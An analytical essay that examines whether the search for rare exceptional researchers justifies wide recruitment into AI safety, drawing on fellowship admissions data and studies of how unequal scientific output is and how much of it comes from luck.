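# Searching for exceptional researchers as a reason to recruit widely into AI safety

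## The argument and the recruitment it defends

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm, including human extinction. It is young and still small. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts the number of full-time workers at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. Many more people now try to join than the training programmes admit, and the programmes may be training more people than the field can employ. One defence of recruiting widely anyway is that a few researchers produce most of the value and nobody can identify them in advance. On this view, a wide intake is worthwhile even if most of the people it attracts never find a place.

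### The work and the way into it

Technical safety research is largely machine-learning research aimed at making AI systems safe rather than more capable. OpenAI runs a fellowship for outside researchers from September 2026 to February 2027. Its stated priorities include safety evaluation (testing what a model can and will do), robustness, oversight of AI agents, and misuse in areas where harm could be severe.

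Policy jobs vary more in how open they are. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026) includes in this category legal research, technical research that bears on policy, lobbying, compliance, and writing internal rules at AI companies. Some of these jobs require a particular citizenship, a security clearance, a law or policy degree, or living in Washington or Brussels, which narrows the pool before anyone judges ability. Policy research fellowships can be more open. GovAI sets no specific requirements for its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* and invites people from government, academia, industry and civil society, though it expects the most promising candidates to have relevant study or experience.

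The sequence of courses, fellowships and hiring rounds through which people enter AI safety is usually called the pipeline. A junior person often starts with a course, such as those BlueDot Impact teaches online. They may then do a part-time project, for instance through SPAR, which pairs people with research mentors remotely. The next step is a full-time fellowship, and then possibly a job. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, a 2026 map of these routes, warns that people with no other experience have little chance of getting into a leading fellowship, and recommends that they start with the courses and part-time programmes.

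A fellowship is a short research job with a mentor. At Pivotal (2026), fellows spend nine weeks in London among about 25 peers, meet an outside mentor every week, and usually finish with a paper or a policy brief. Strong projects can get up to six more months of funding. MATS (2026) advertises a twelve-week fellowship in Berkeley or London for winter 2027. It pays $6,400 a month, covers housing, meals and travel, and gives fellows on technical tracks up to $16,000 a month for computing.

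Real careers are less orderly, as several histories in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026) show. Its author, Asya Bergal, is a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of *Superintelligence*, a book about AI risk, in his first week of university in 2015, and went on to train in machine learning. He later paused a doctorate, spent early 2023 at MATS and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Ryan Kidd, who now co-leads MATS, had earlier applied unsuccessfully to two research institutes. Bergal chose people whose work she rates highly, so the histories show how successful people entered the field but give little evidence of how often entrants succeed.

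### How many apply and how many get in

MATS, whose initials stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, publishes unusually full admissions figures. Its summer 2026 round was its largest yet, with room for 120 fellows and 100 mentors according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers for that round:

| Stage | People | Share of all applicants |
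|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors' review | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Appeared on a mentor's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Got an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

A language model first screened out only people who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Language models then graded the rest of the applications against rubrics, and MATS used the scores to cut 1,187 people, more than at any other step. Mentors reviewed the remaining 804 and drew up ranked lists, from which 126 people got offers and 63 went onto a waiting list. This was the first round in which MATS reviewed applications centrally; until then, each mentor's group had read its own.

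Applicants could choose several tracks, so the figures by track overlap. Of the 1,683 people who chose empirical research, 107 received an offer (6.4%), compared with 17 of the 445 who chose policy and strategy (3.8%) and 6 of the 277 who chose compute infrastructure (2.2%). In 2026 MATS began moving to three fellowships a year, so the summer application round is one of several.

Other programmes are even harder to get into. Pivotal typically accepts about 3% of applicants and estimates that similar programmes accept between 1% and 5%. Żurek finds that many fellowships accept fewer than 3%. These rates are per application, so someone who applies to several programmes has a better chance of getting into at least one. Żurek also notes that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, so the low rates depend on admission standards as well as the number of places.

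Even so, the total number of fellows is large. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 to graduate from research programmes in 2026. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate from Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run such programmes, of around 2,000 research fellows and only about 300 in other kinds of work. The number of distinct people is probably somewhat smaller, because some go from one fellowship to the next while they look for a job. The programmes still seem to produce more new researchers in a year than the entire field had in 2025, which 80,000 Hours put at "over a thousand" people, though the true total may be well above that.

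The complaint that the field attracts more people than it can take is several years old. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, an earlier post, described strong candidates that both training programmes and research organisations had turned away, and called this a huge waste of talent. In 2023 MATS publicly answered the charge that programmes like its own were producing more aspiring researchers than there were jobs, arguing in part that alumni were founding organisations that would hire others.

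### Three groups that the debate runs together

Rejected applicants are the largest group around any fellowship. MATS had 2,077 in summer 2026, including those on the waiting list. Some had spent an hour on a form, while others had perhaps prepared for a year, and admissions figures do not show how many did each.

Unplaced fellows, a far smaller group, were admitted to a fellowship and did the research, but then found no lasting paid work on AI safety. Żurek quotes a MATS figure that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in the field, but suspects that less prestigious programmes do worse.

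According to 80,000 Hours, BlueDot's courses have reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now have full-time AI safety jobs. Many of the roughly 6,000 others presumably wanted to understand the subject and never looked for a job in it, so it would be a mistake to count them all as people harmed by over-recruitment.

The complaint that 97% of applicants fail is about rejections, while the complaint that the field trains more researchers than it can hire is about fellows who don't find jobs. More fellowship places would help with rejections but could make the hiring problem worse. Here, "entrant" means anyone who spends substantial time trying to join the field, whether or not a programme admits them. This includes an applicant who prepared for a year but not someone who took a course out of curiosity. One person can move between the groups, as Kidd did.

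### The six premises

In this argument, an exceptional researcher is someone who contributes many times as much as the typical researcher. In calculations that require a number, the top 1% of a pool can stand in for this group, which means 22 people among MATS's summer applicants. The argument for recruiting widely to find such people has six premises.

1. Researchers' output is very unequal. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when extreme values are common enough that a few cases make up much of the total. Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd, in *How much does performance differ between people?*, found that the top 1% account for anything between 4% and over 80% of the total, depending on the field. If AI safety research sits near the bottom of that range, a rare find cannot repay the cost of attracting a crowd, and wide recruitment has to justify itself by what ordinary entrants do.

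2. A larger pool contains more of the best people. If wider publicity brings in only weaker candidates, the case for expanding recruitment falls, although the case for keeping the present pool may survive.

3. Programmes can recognise exceptional people once they have applied. Suppose that they choose no better than a lottery would. The number of exceptional fellows then depends on how many places there are and on the average quality of the pool, and its size stops mattering. An applicant pool of 2,203 would be worth no more than an equally good pool of 500, and the other 1,700 people would have applied for nothing.

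4. The exceptional people would not have come otherwise. If they would have found their own way in, the programme deserves no credit for them, however brilliant they turn out to be, and open recruitment loses its advantage over a few direct invitations. A programme that brings someone in a year early earns credit for the year.

5. The field can use them. Even a superb newcomer requires a salary, computing power and often a mentor. If these are missing, then the conclusion that money should go to recruitment falls, and the money should go to mentors and new organisations first.

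6. The losses to everyone else are smaller than the gain. "Everyone else" includes the entrants who end up unplaced. It also includes other catastrophic-risk fields, such as biosecurity, nuclear risk and resilience to the collapse of food supplies or infrastructure, which some of those entrants would otherwise have joined. If the losses are larger, the whole argument fails, even with an exceptional researcher found and hired.

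The premises combine in a way that a short formula makes plain. Let *E* be the number of additional exceptional people whom wider recruitment brings into the pool, *r* the chance that a programme recognises one of them, *c* the chance that the person would not have joined the field anyway, *u* the chance that the field then puts the person to good use, *V* the value of that person's work, and *L* the total loss to everyone else. The argument claims that

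*E* × *r* × *c* × *u* × *V* > *L*.

Because the three chances multiply, if each is one half, only one eighth of the hoped-for gain remains, even before subtracting the losses. The chances are probably not independent. Candidates with outstanding records are easy to recognise but are also the most likely to have entered the field without help, so a programme that is good at spotting them may add little.

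There is also some tension between the idea that programmes can recognise exceptional people and the idea that nobody can pick them out in advance. The argument works only where promise is hidden at the start and becomes visible later. Recruiters who could name exceptional people beforehand would write to them and skip the open call, and the search would find nobody if programmes still could not recognise them after an application and three months of supervised research. MATS took roughly this position in 2023, when it gave as the reason for its four-month extension that two months is sometimes too short to tell who is truly promising. On that account the fellowship is part of the search, and the search's downsides include the fellows who do not work out as well as the applicants who never got in.

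### Who makes the argument

Nobody quoted here states all six premises. The list is a reconstruction from shorter statements, most of which include only the first one or two premises and rely on the rest without stating them.

80,000 Hours says that talent is heavy-tailed, meaning that "top performers are considerably more productive than their peers", so the field gains disproportionately when highly skilled people join. As support, it notes that some jobs draw hundreds of applicants, only a small fraction of whom have what the employer wants. It briefly acknowledges that recruiters may steer people into work less valuable than their other options, but judges that such outcomes are much rarer than good ones.

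*Two Buckets*, a 2026 essay by an organiser of the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, is the most open about hoping to find a single exceptional person. The writer would consider it an outstanding success if the group found "the next Neel or Beth", and perhaps the source of most of the writer's lifetime impact. The names refer to Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, and Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR. Yet the essay also says that not everyone should work on AI safety, and that such people have become harder to spot as the field has grown noisier. This is a difficulty for the argument, because a growing pool can contain more exceptional people and still make each of them harder to find.

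Trevor Levin made the argument from the perspective of people considering the field in *Even more early career EAs should try AI safety technical* ("EAs" are members of the effective altruism movement). Levin argued that people cannot know whether they would be very good at safety research until they try it, and that the potential impact is so large that even a small chance of being very good justifies a few months' trial. In May 2023 Levin stood by much of the reasoning but withdrew the conclusion, because policy work had come to look more tractable and technical research less so.

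Levin's post also describes a dispute that complicates the link between inequality and wide search. Some people in the field believed that only a handful of thinkers of John von Neumann's rank could make real progress, and that "mere geniuses" would get in the way. But people of that rank probably know it already, for instance from winning a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In that case, everyone else has good reason to stay away, and recruiters could approach a short list of medallists instead of making an open call. The argument for wide search can therefore fail when inequality is too extreme, as well as when it is too mild. Levin replied that some very able people probably do not know that they are, partly for reasons of race and gender, and that less exceptional researchers might turn out to matter after all.

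*A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* starts from the same premise but reaches a different conclusion. It holds that most of the impact in technical research comes from the top few percentiles of researchers, infers that the value of one more researcher of median ability is unclear, and suggests that many technical researchers may be better off doing something else. Inequality raises the value of the best recruits but lowers the relative value of the rest, so it does not by itself favour a wide intake. Whether finding the best recruits justifies taking in the others depends on the other five premises.

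### Two other defences of wide recruitment

Many arguments for recruitment don't depend on finding exceptional talent. The most common of these is that ordinary entrants are useful too. Bergal gives the simple version, known as the multiplier argument, in which someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on the problem nearly doubles their own lifetime contribution. 80,000 Hours applies the same reasoning to BlueDot. If its courses made each of the nearly 1,000 people now in full-time jobs just 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot would deserve credit for almost 100 careers, even if none of those people were exceptional.

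Most of the evidence for this defence is evidence that recruitment changes careers. In a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, Bergal's team found that 60% named a programme or organisation the team was funding as one of the four biggest influences on their path. This figure depends on respondents' own accounts of what influenced them. The survey also reached people who had stayed or looked promising, so it provides little information about those who tried and left.

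The multiplier argument and the case for searching for exceptional people depend on different facts. If researchers' output were fairly equal, there would be little reason to search, but the multiplier argument would be unaffected. The multiplier argument would fail if the field had no room for most newcomers, though the search could still be worthwhile if it found a few exceptional people. The two can even conflict, since Levin pointed out that when impact is very unequal, persuading three people to join does not mean adding three times one's own impact, or even a small fraction of it.

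Political weight is the other alternative reason to recruit widely. Many people who join protests against AI companies will never take a research job, but *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* suggests that they could still help build political support for a slowdown or for compulsory safety checks on new models. It also raises the question of whether they should have a separate pipeline. Political weight depends on the number of supporters, and voters and campaigners can give their support without leaving their careers or entering a fellowship. It can therefore justify a very large public campaign without justifying any additional research fellows.

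## How much researchers differ, and how much of the difference is luck

The case for searching through thousands of applicants depends on a few of them contributing far more than the rest. Results in science are certainly unequal, but it is less clear how unequal they are and how much of the inequality comes from the researchers themselves rather than luck. A programme can't select for luck, so only the differences between researchers support a wide search.

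### Three shapes of inequality

In a normal distribution, or bell curve, most people are close to the average and extreme cases are very rare. Suppose the output of 1,000 people is normally distributed, with an average of 100 units each and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. The best ten average 140 units and together produce 1.4% of the total, compared with 1% if everyone were equal.

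In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. Output itself bunches at the low end and trails off to the right. How much it does so depends on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm. The top 1% produce a share of the total equal to Φ(σ − 2.33), where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below *x*. Their share is 9.2% when σ = 1 and 37% when σ = 2.

A power law has an even heavier tail, because the same inequality is repeated within every top group. Under the 80/20 rule, for example, the top fifth of people produce 80% of the total output, the top fifth of that group produce 80% of that 80%, and so on. After three steps, the top 0.8% of people account for 51% of the output. The top 1% account for about 53%.

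Log-normal distributions arise when advantages multiply. Suppose a researcher's output depends on six qualities, such as choice of problem, technical skill and persistence, and each one multiplies the effect of the others. Someone who is 30% above average on all six produces 4.8 times as much (1.3⁶) as someone who is average on all six. Someone who is 30% below average on all six produces 0.12 times as much (0.7⁶). The first researcher therefore produces 41 times as much as the second, although they differ by less than a factor of two on each quality. If the qualities added instead of multiplying, the overall difference would also be less than a factor of two.

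Multiplying many independent factors tends to produce a log-normal distribution, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. *Power law?*, an essay on choosing between these distributions, treats a good log-normal fit as a hint that many factors multiply, and notes that several mechanisms can produce a power law. The share held by the top 1% also grows with the number of factors. If the logarithm of each factor has σ = 0.3, the top 1% account for 2.9% of the total with two factors, 5.6% with six and 9.9% with twelve.

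### What the evidence across fields shows

Daniel and Todd's 2021 review, *How much does performance differ between people?*, gathered figures from many occupations on the share of the total that top performers account for. In heavy-tailed fields, the low end of its range for the top 1% is 4%, barely above the 3% to 3.7% among people such as cooks and mail carriers, whose performance seems to follow a bell curve. At the other extreme, the top 0.5% of start-ups funded by the investor Y Combinator made up more than two thirds of the total market value.

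Science lies between these extremes. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?*, Todd's shorter account of the same review, opens with a common claim that the top 10% of scientists receive five times as many citations over a career as the other 90%. If this compares averages per person, the top 10% receive about 36% of all citations. If citations also follow a log-normal distribution, the top 1% receive about 8%.

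These are ex post differences, meaning differences in what people turned out to achieve. A recruiter needs to know about ex ante differences, meaning those that could have been predicted beforehand. Lottery tickets have enormous ex post differences but no ex ante differences, because every ticket had the same chance of winning.

Daniel and Todd consider science the clearest case in which ex ante differences are also heavy-tailed. Past citations predict future citations and prizes, and scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad predict later success in mathematics. However, they warn that we can't infer the shape of the distribution from a correlation, because a test can predict performance fairly well even if its top scorers perform only modestly better than average. They still guess that heavy-tailed ex ante differences are widespread in complex work whose results can spread without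 limit, though they are slightly less confident of this than before their review.

One commenter on the review, who works in finance, objected to the term "heavy-tailed". Mathematicians count every log-normal distribution as heavy-tailed, including those that look almost normal. In a log-normal distribution with a variance of 0.1 on the logarithmic scale, the top 1% account for 2.2% of the total, less than the 3.5% they account for in the right-hand half of a bell curve, which counts as thin-tailed. If two qualities that each vary as much as IQ scores are multiplied together, the top 1% account for 1.6%.

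Even if success depends on several factors multiplied together, it doesn't follow that attracting the top 1% is vital unless the factors are numerous or vary a great deal. The commenter had often seen people draw that conclusion by reasoning that such success must be heavy-tailed. Daniel agreed with the mathematics, and the review advises readers to ask how heavy a tail is. Calling research talent "heavy-tailed" therefore does very little to support the recruitment argument without an estimate of how heavy the tail is.

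### The dispute over power laws

*The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) found that a power law fitted researchers' publication counts better than a normal distribution did in all 54 academic fields it examined. On average, the misfit of the normal curve was nearly two billion times larger. The counts covered papers that 490,185 researchers had published in the top five journals of each field over nine and a half years. This was the largest of the paper's studies, which together used 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. Psychologists who study work had long assumed that job performance follows a bell curve, and some had adjusted their data to fit one.

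That ratio reflects how badly the normal curve fits more than how well the power law does. The sample averaged fewer than two publications per researcher and excluded anyone with none, so the data lacked the left side of a normal curve. O'Boyle and Aguinis also compared only these two distributions, and however much better a power law fits than a normal curve, it may still fit worse than a log-normal.

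Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, argued that the extreme results came from the choice of measures. They listed seven conditions that a measure of job performance should meet, including that it reflect behaviour and combine many separate behaviours, and found that measures closer to meeting them fitted a normal distribution better. Chambers (2016), in a doctoral dissertation, similarly found that managers' ratings fitted a normal distribution, while objective measures fitted an exponential one, which has a heavier tail. O'Boyle and Aguinis had left out managers' ratings because employers often train managers to grade along a bell curve.

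Part of this disagreement is about what "performance" means. How well people do their work seems to vary modestly, while their results vary much more. AI safety recruiters want results, but only to the extent that the recruit would cause them.

Aguinis later moved away from the power law. *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017) compared seven distributions across 229 samples covering about 625,000 people. Distributions with an exponential tail probably described 75% of the samples best. The paper also linked each family of distributions to a process that could produce it. The table shows each process with a numerical example of the distribution's shape.

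| Distribution | Process that could produce it | Share of the top 1% in an example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Something reduces the differences between people | 1.4% (average 100, standard deviation 15) |
| Exponential | Some people add a larger fixed amount in each period | 5.6% |
| Log-normal | Past output increases future output in proportion | 9.2% (σ = 1) |
| Power law | A few people have huge, unpredictable jumps in output | 53% (80/20 rule) |

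Power laws can be more extreme than the 80/20 rule. Joo and colleagues simulated one for 1,000 people in which the top 10% produced 99.5% of the total, and the best performer produced more than seven times as much as the second best. If researchers differed that much, almost any search for the best one would be worthwhile.

The most recent evidence favours a thinner upper tail than a power law's. In *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors*, Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis (2026) studied 1,323 computer scientists and 524 biologists at US universities who had won federal research grants, as well as German fighter pilots of the Second World War, American Olympic swimmers and French Olympic fencers. In all five groups, a log-normal distribution described the upper tail better than a power law or a geometric distribution, the whole-number equivalent of the exponential.

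The computer scientists are probably the closest of these groups to technical AI safety researchers. Their median award total was 8 and their highest was 79, roughly ten times as much. The biologists' median was 16 and their highest was 213. Everyone in the data had a total of at least two, so these figures only show differences among successful applicants.

The best-fitting distribution also changed with circumstances. The geometric distribution fitted best for biologists who won their first awards between 1996 and 2000, when the budget of the main US medical research agency was doubling. A power law fitted best for American swimmers from 1980 to 2016, a period that includes Michael Phelps. Inequality of results therefore depends on the competition's rules and resources as well as on who takes part.

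Zhukov and colleagues interpret the log-normal pattern as a sign of fairly open competition, in which skill has repeated chances to accumulate. An announcement from the University of Houston (2026), where two of them work, describes the method as working backward from the pattern of success to the kind of competition. But the shape of a distribution is weak evidence about its cause, because either skill or luck can produce a log-normal.

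### Separating ability from luck

Luck, like skill, can accumulate. A paper that happens to get early attention is easier to find, so more people cite it, which makes it even easier to find. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, and it can turn a small initial difference, or none, into a very large one. Daniel and Todd report that the top 1% of bestselling authors stay on the *New York Times* list more than 25 times as long as the median author on it. A commenter on their post doubted that these authors are 25 times as talented, and suspected instead that they and their marketing teams are slightly better in a market where the winner takes most of the sales.

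*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) tried to separate the personal part of scientific success from the rest. Its main sample was 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years, and it measured each paper by its citations after ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between, and their papers did not get steadily better before it.

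This suggests that chance plays a large part, but chance alone did not fit the data. Sinatra and colleagues simulated careers in which every paper drew its citations from the same distribution, whoever wrote it. The simulation failed to reproduce how a scientist's best paper related to the number and quality of their other papers. They therefore modelled the impact of each paper as

impact = *Q* × *p*,

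where *Q* is a fixed number for each scientist and *p* is luck, drawn afresh for each paper from a distribution that is the same for everyone. Three physicists who had each written about 100 papers had *Q* values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49. The first one's typical paper thus received almost seven times as many citations as the third's.

Because *Q* and *p* multiply, their variances add on the logarithmic scale. The variance was 0.93 for log *p* and 0.21 for log *Q*. The personal factor, *Q*, therefore explains 0.21 / 1.14, or 18%, of the variation between individual papers, and luck, *p*, explains the other 82%.

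Luck averages out over a longer record. The personal factor explains 31% of the variation between scientists' average results after two papers and 87% after thirty. Sinatra and colleagues estimate that the error in measuring someone's *Q* falls below 10% after about 20 papers. So there can be large and lasting differences between people that don't show up in the one or two papers a fellow might write.

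The variances imply that a physicist at the 99th percentile of *Q* writes papers with about 2.9 times the impact of the median physicist's. If everyone wrote the same number of papers, the top 1% by *Q* could expect to receive 3.1% of all citations, which is close to the figure for cooks and mail carriers. Including differences in how many papers physicists write raises the expected share of the top 1% to about 7%.

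These figures probably understate how much beginners differ, because they leave out physicists who gave up early. The physicists they cover published steadily for 20 years and had already passed several rounds of selection.

*Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) applied the same model to 1.2 million scientists and to millions of people in film, music and publishing. The model gives a high *Q* only to people who succeed repeatedly. The film director Christopher Nolan scores 1,719, while Michael Curtiz, who directed *Casablanca* but had no other success on that scale, scores 4.8. In all 28 fields, luck explained more than half of the variation between individual works. In science, its share ranged from 51.7% in theoretical computer science to 55.5% in astronomy.

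On those figures, luck accounts for much less than the 82% found among the physicists. One possible reason is that the larger sample may include a wider range of ability. Another is that when *Q* is estimated from only a few works, some luck gets counted as ability. In either case, the personal factor explains somewhere between a fifth and a half of the variation in a single piece of work.

*Q* could reflect something other than talent, such as education, the scientist's institution or the habits of a subfield. Sinatra and colleagues say they don't know where it comes from. A physicist whose high *Q* comes from working at a famous laboratory may not keep it after moving into AI safety. In that case, the field would gain more by building good research groups than by searching for people.

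Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, shows that a model in which all scientists are equally able can produce similar results. In this model, scientists copy many of their citations from other papers' reference lists, and are more likely to copy a citation if its author is already well cited. Simkin simulated 1,000 scientists with 25 papers each and looked at the 25 most-cited papers. In more than half of the runs, at least one scientist had written three or more of them. If citations had been assigned at random, the chance would have been about 0.2%.

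Simkin cites earlier work that traced repeated misprints through reference lists and concluded that scientists copy about 80% of citations. In one case, 400 papers cited an article that did not exist because their authors had forgotten to delete a sample reference from a publisher's template.

Even so, Simkin doesn't conclude that citations are pure luck. Winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, are almost 30 times as common among the most-cited mathematicians as they would be by chance. The simulation shows only that a stable record of success doesn't prove a stable difference in ability. *Research Funding as a Decision Problem Under Heavy-Tailed Uncertainty* (Sorzano and Pueche-Granados, 2026) reports that scientists' past performance gives meaningful but imperfect information about their later productivity and impact, though either ability or cumulative advantage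 would produce that pattern.

### Why the argument needs the personal factor to be large

If differences in results were entirely luck, the field would gain from hiring more researchers and funding more projects. It would gain nothing from choosing among applicants, because those it rejected would have been as likely to succeed as those it hired. A heavy tail produced by luck would therefore be a reason to create more research jobs, but not to attract more applicants than there are jobs.

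The next table gives the share of total output to expect from the 1% of people with the most ability, for cases between the extremes. In the model, output is ability multiplied by luck, and both are log-normally distributed. The first column of results is for a field in which the 1% of people with the highest output produce 9.2% of the total, and the second is for one in which they produce 37%.

| Variation due to the person | Expected share if the ex post share is 9.2% | Expected share if the ex post share is 37% |
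|---|---|---|
| All of it | 9.2% | 37% |
| Half | 5.3% | 18% |
| One fifth | 3.0% | 7.6% |
| None | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Each percentage point is the output of one average researcher. If a fifth of the variation comes from the researchers themselves, someone in the top 1% is worth 3 average researchers in the first field and 7.6 in the second. Judging by past results alone would have put the second figure at 37. The figures of 3 and 7.6 are upper limits on what a search can gain, because they assume ability can be measured perfectly.

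Measured success can also exaggerate how much researchers differ. Another commenter on Daniel and Todd's post imagined a funder choosing between the best scientist and a slightly weaker one. The best may get 1,000 more citations, but the other's work is probably not much worse, and the best scientist may end up using it anyway. Daniel replied that people who want to do good should care about outcomes, whether those come from talent, resources or luck. That is a reasonable way to judge the world, but it doesn't help a recruiter, because if one of two people will make a discovery and luck decides which, recruiting the eventual winner adds little.

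### The evidence from AI safety itself

Nobody has a good measure of how much AI safety researchers differ in how far they reduce risk, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that did not happen, let alone divide up the credit for preventing it. The claim that most of the impact comes from the top few per cent of safety researchers is a judgement by people who know the field, often supported by analogies with science or start-ups.

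Citations are the most obvious substitute, but they work even less well in AI safety than in physics. The method of Sinatra and colleagues requires ten years of citations and about 20 papers per person. AI safety had only a few dozen full-time workers in 2017, so very few people have a long enough record. Even in a mature field, citations can miss outstanding work. Simkin found that a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists includes only 22 of 60 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, is not on the list. Citations would also miss a safety researcher who persuades an AI company to delay a dangerous model but publishes nothing.

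Counting the organisations someone has founded is no better, since the count partly reflects access to funders and good timing. Reputation may be the best guide, because colleagues can see unpublished work and judge its quality. But the field is small and depends on a few funders, so an early success can bring the staff, computing power and collaborators that make the next success more likely. Colleagues can't easily distinguish this cumulative advantage from ability.

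A more basic difficulty is that research can do harm. Log-normal distributions and power laws include only positive values, but a safety researcher's contribution can be negative, for instance if a technique mainly makes AI systems more capable or gives a company false confidence in an unsafe system. Some of the field's most influential people could be increasing risk, and a recruiter who looked only for large influence could not distinguish them from those who reduce it.

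How much researchers differ probably also depends on the kind of work. 80,000 Hours lists several conditions that produce heavy tails, including complex and autonomous work, output that can spread without limit, and winner-take-most markets. Developing a new method for detecting deception in AI models fits the first two, since every company could adopt the method. Someone who runs safety tests or checks compliance with a regulation can do only a limited number each week, so differences in output may be closer to those in an ordinary profession. The premise that a few people contribute far more than the rest is therefore more plausible for those who start new lines of research than for people in many of the policy and evaluation jobs that the pipeline also fills.

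Daniel and Todd give a reason to lean towards assuming inequality when the evidence is this thin. Suppose the top 1% are equally likely to account for 3% or 30% of the value. The average is 16.5%, more than five times the lower figure, so even a moderate chance of extreme inequality can justify some searching. They add that the effect weakens as the chance gets smaller. No data exist on how large that chance is in AI safety.

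Judging by the figures from science, a researcher in the top 1% is worth about three to eight average ones. The difference could be larger among beginners, whose abilities vary more, or in a young field where one good idea can start a whole line of work. But assuming a hundredfold difference means relying on a judgement about AI safety that the evidence from other sciences doesn't support.

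## What a larger pool of candidates adds

A larger pool should contain more exceptional people, and its best candidate should be better than the best in a smaller pool. How much the field gains depends on how quickly the quality of the best candidate rises as the pool grows, and on whether the field has work for the people it attracts.

### How fast the best candidate improves

Take a bell curve of ability, and score each candidate by how many standard deviations they are above the average. The best of 100 people drawn at random scores about 2.5 on average, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. No exact formula exists for these figures. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* obtains 2.51 for 100 people by numerical integration and 3.85 for 10,000 by simulation. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard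 deviation, and probability density function*, give an approximation for pools of up to 100 million people:

expected best score ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴.

For *n* = 1,000 this comes to 3.24. The score rises slowly because *n* is inside two logarithms, and going from 10,000 people to 100,000 would add only about half a standard deviation.

Whether half a standard deviation matters depends on how output is distributed. The next table gives the best candidate's expected output, as a multiple of the average person's, under three distributions: a bell curve with a standard deviation of a quarter of the average, a log-normal with σ = 1, and a power law with an exponent of 2. Under the power law, four times as many people reach any given output as reach double that output.

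| Pool | Bell curve | Log-normal | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 | 8.2 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 17 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 30 | 89 |

With the bell curve, making the pool ten times as large raises the best candidate's output by about 10%. With the log-normal, it roughly doubles that output. With the power law, it multiplies that output by 3.2 (the square root of ten), however large the pool already is. With the more extreme power law behind the 80/20 rule, the multiple would be about seven.

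In all three cases, the gain per added candidate falls as the pool grows. Under the log-normal distribution, each of the 900 people who take the pool from 100 to 1,000 adds about 0.009 of an average person's output to the expected best, and each of the next 9,000 adds about 0.0015. The gain falls more slowly under the power law, where each of the later candidates adds about a third as much as each of the earlier ones.

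The log-normal and the power law in the table would be hard to tell apart in ordinary data, since the top 1% account for 9.2% of the total under the log-normal and 10% under the power law. But the best of 10,000 people is worth 30 average people under the log-normal and 89 under the power law. The share of the top 1%, which most studies report, is therefore a poor guide to the value of a very large search. Zhukov and colleagues found evidence that upper tails are log-normal, which is a reason to prefer the lower figure of 30.

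Even the lower figure is probably too high, because it is based on the assumption that all the variation comes from the person and none from luck. Sinatra and colleagues found a much smaller spread in physicists' personal factor. With that spread, the best person in a pool of 1,000 would be expected to be worth 4.0 average researchers, compared with 2.9 in a pool of 100, a gain of about 40%.

### Room for everyone, or a fixed number of places

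If everyone recruited can do useful work, total output rises with the number of researchers, however ability is distributed among them. Ten times as many researchers of the same quality produce about ten times as much, provided they don't duplicate each other's work. In that case, the multiplier argument is enough to justify recruiting widely, and recruiters don't need an argument about exceptional people.

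When a programme has a fixed number of places, a new applicant adds something only by displacing someone else, and the gain is the difference between their outputs. The figures below are for a programme that has 100 places and chooses perfectly from applicants whose output is log-normal with σ = 1. They are in multiples of the average applicant's output.

| Applicants | Average person admitted | Weakest person admitted | Expected gain from one more applicant |
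|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.2 | 0.03 |

In the smaller pool, one more applicant has a 10% chance of getting in. A successful applicant produces 3.9 on average and displaces someone who would have produced 2.2, so the expected gain is 0.1 × 1.7, or 0.17. In the larger pool, the chance is 1% and the difference is 3.0, so the expected gain is 0.03.

The total gain can still be large. The 9,000 additional applicants raise the combined output of the 100 people admitted from 389 to 924 times that of an average applicant, or from about 3.9 to 9.2 times per person. The figure per person would rise from 2.1 to 3.1 with the physicists' smaller spread, and from 1.4 to 1.7 with the bell curve. So when the number of places is fixed, the case for a wide search depends on how unequal people's output is.

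As a programme gets more applicants, an additional place becomes worth more and an additional applicant worth less, which also changes what a funder should pay for. An additional place would go to the best person turned away, who is nearly as good as the weakest person admitted. That place is worth 2.2 in the smaller pool, about 13 times as much as one more applicant, and 6.2 in the larger pool, about 200 times as much as one more applicant.

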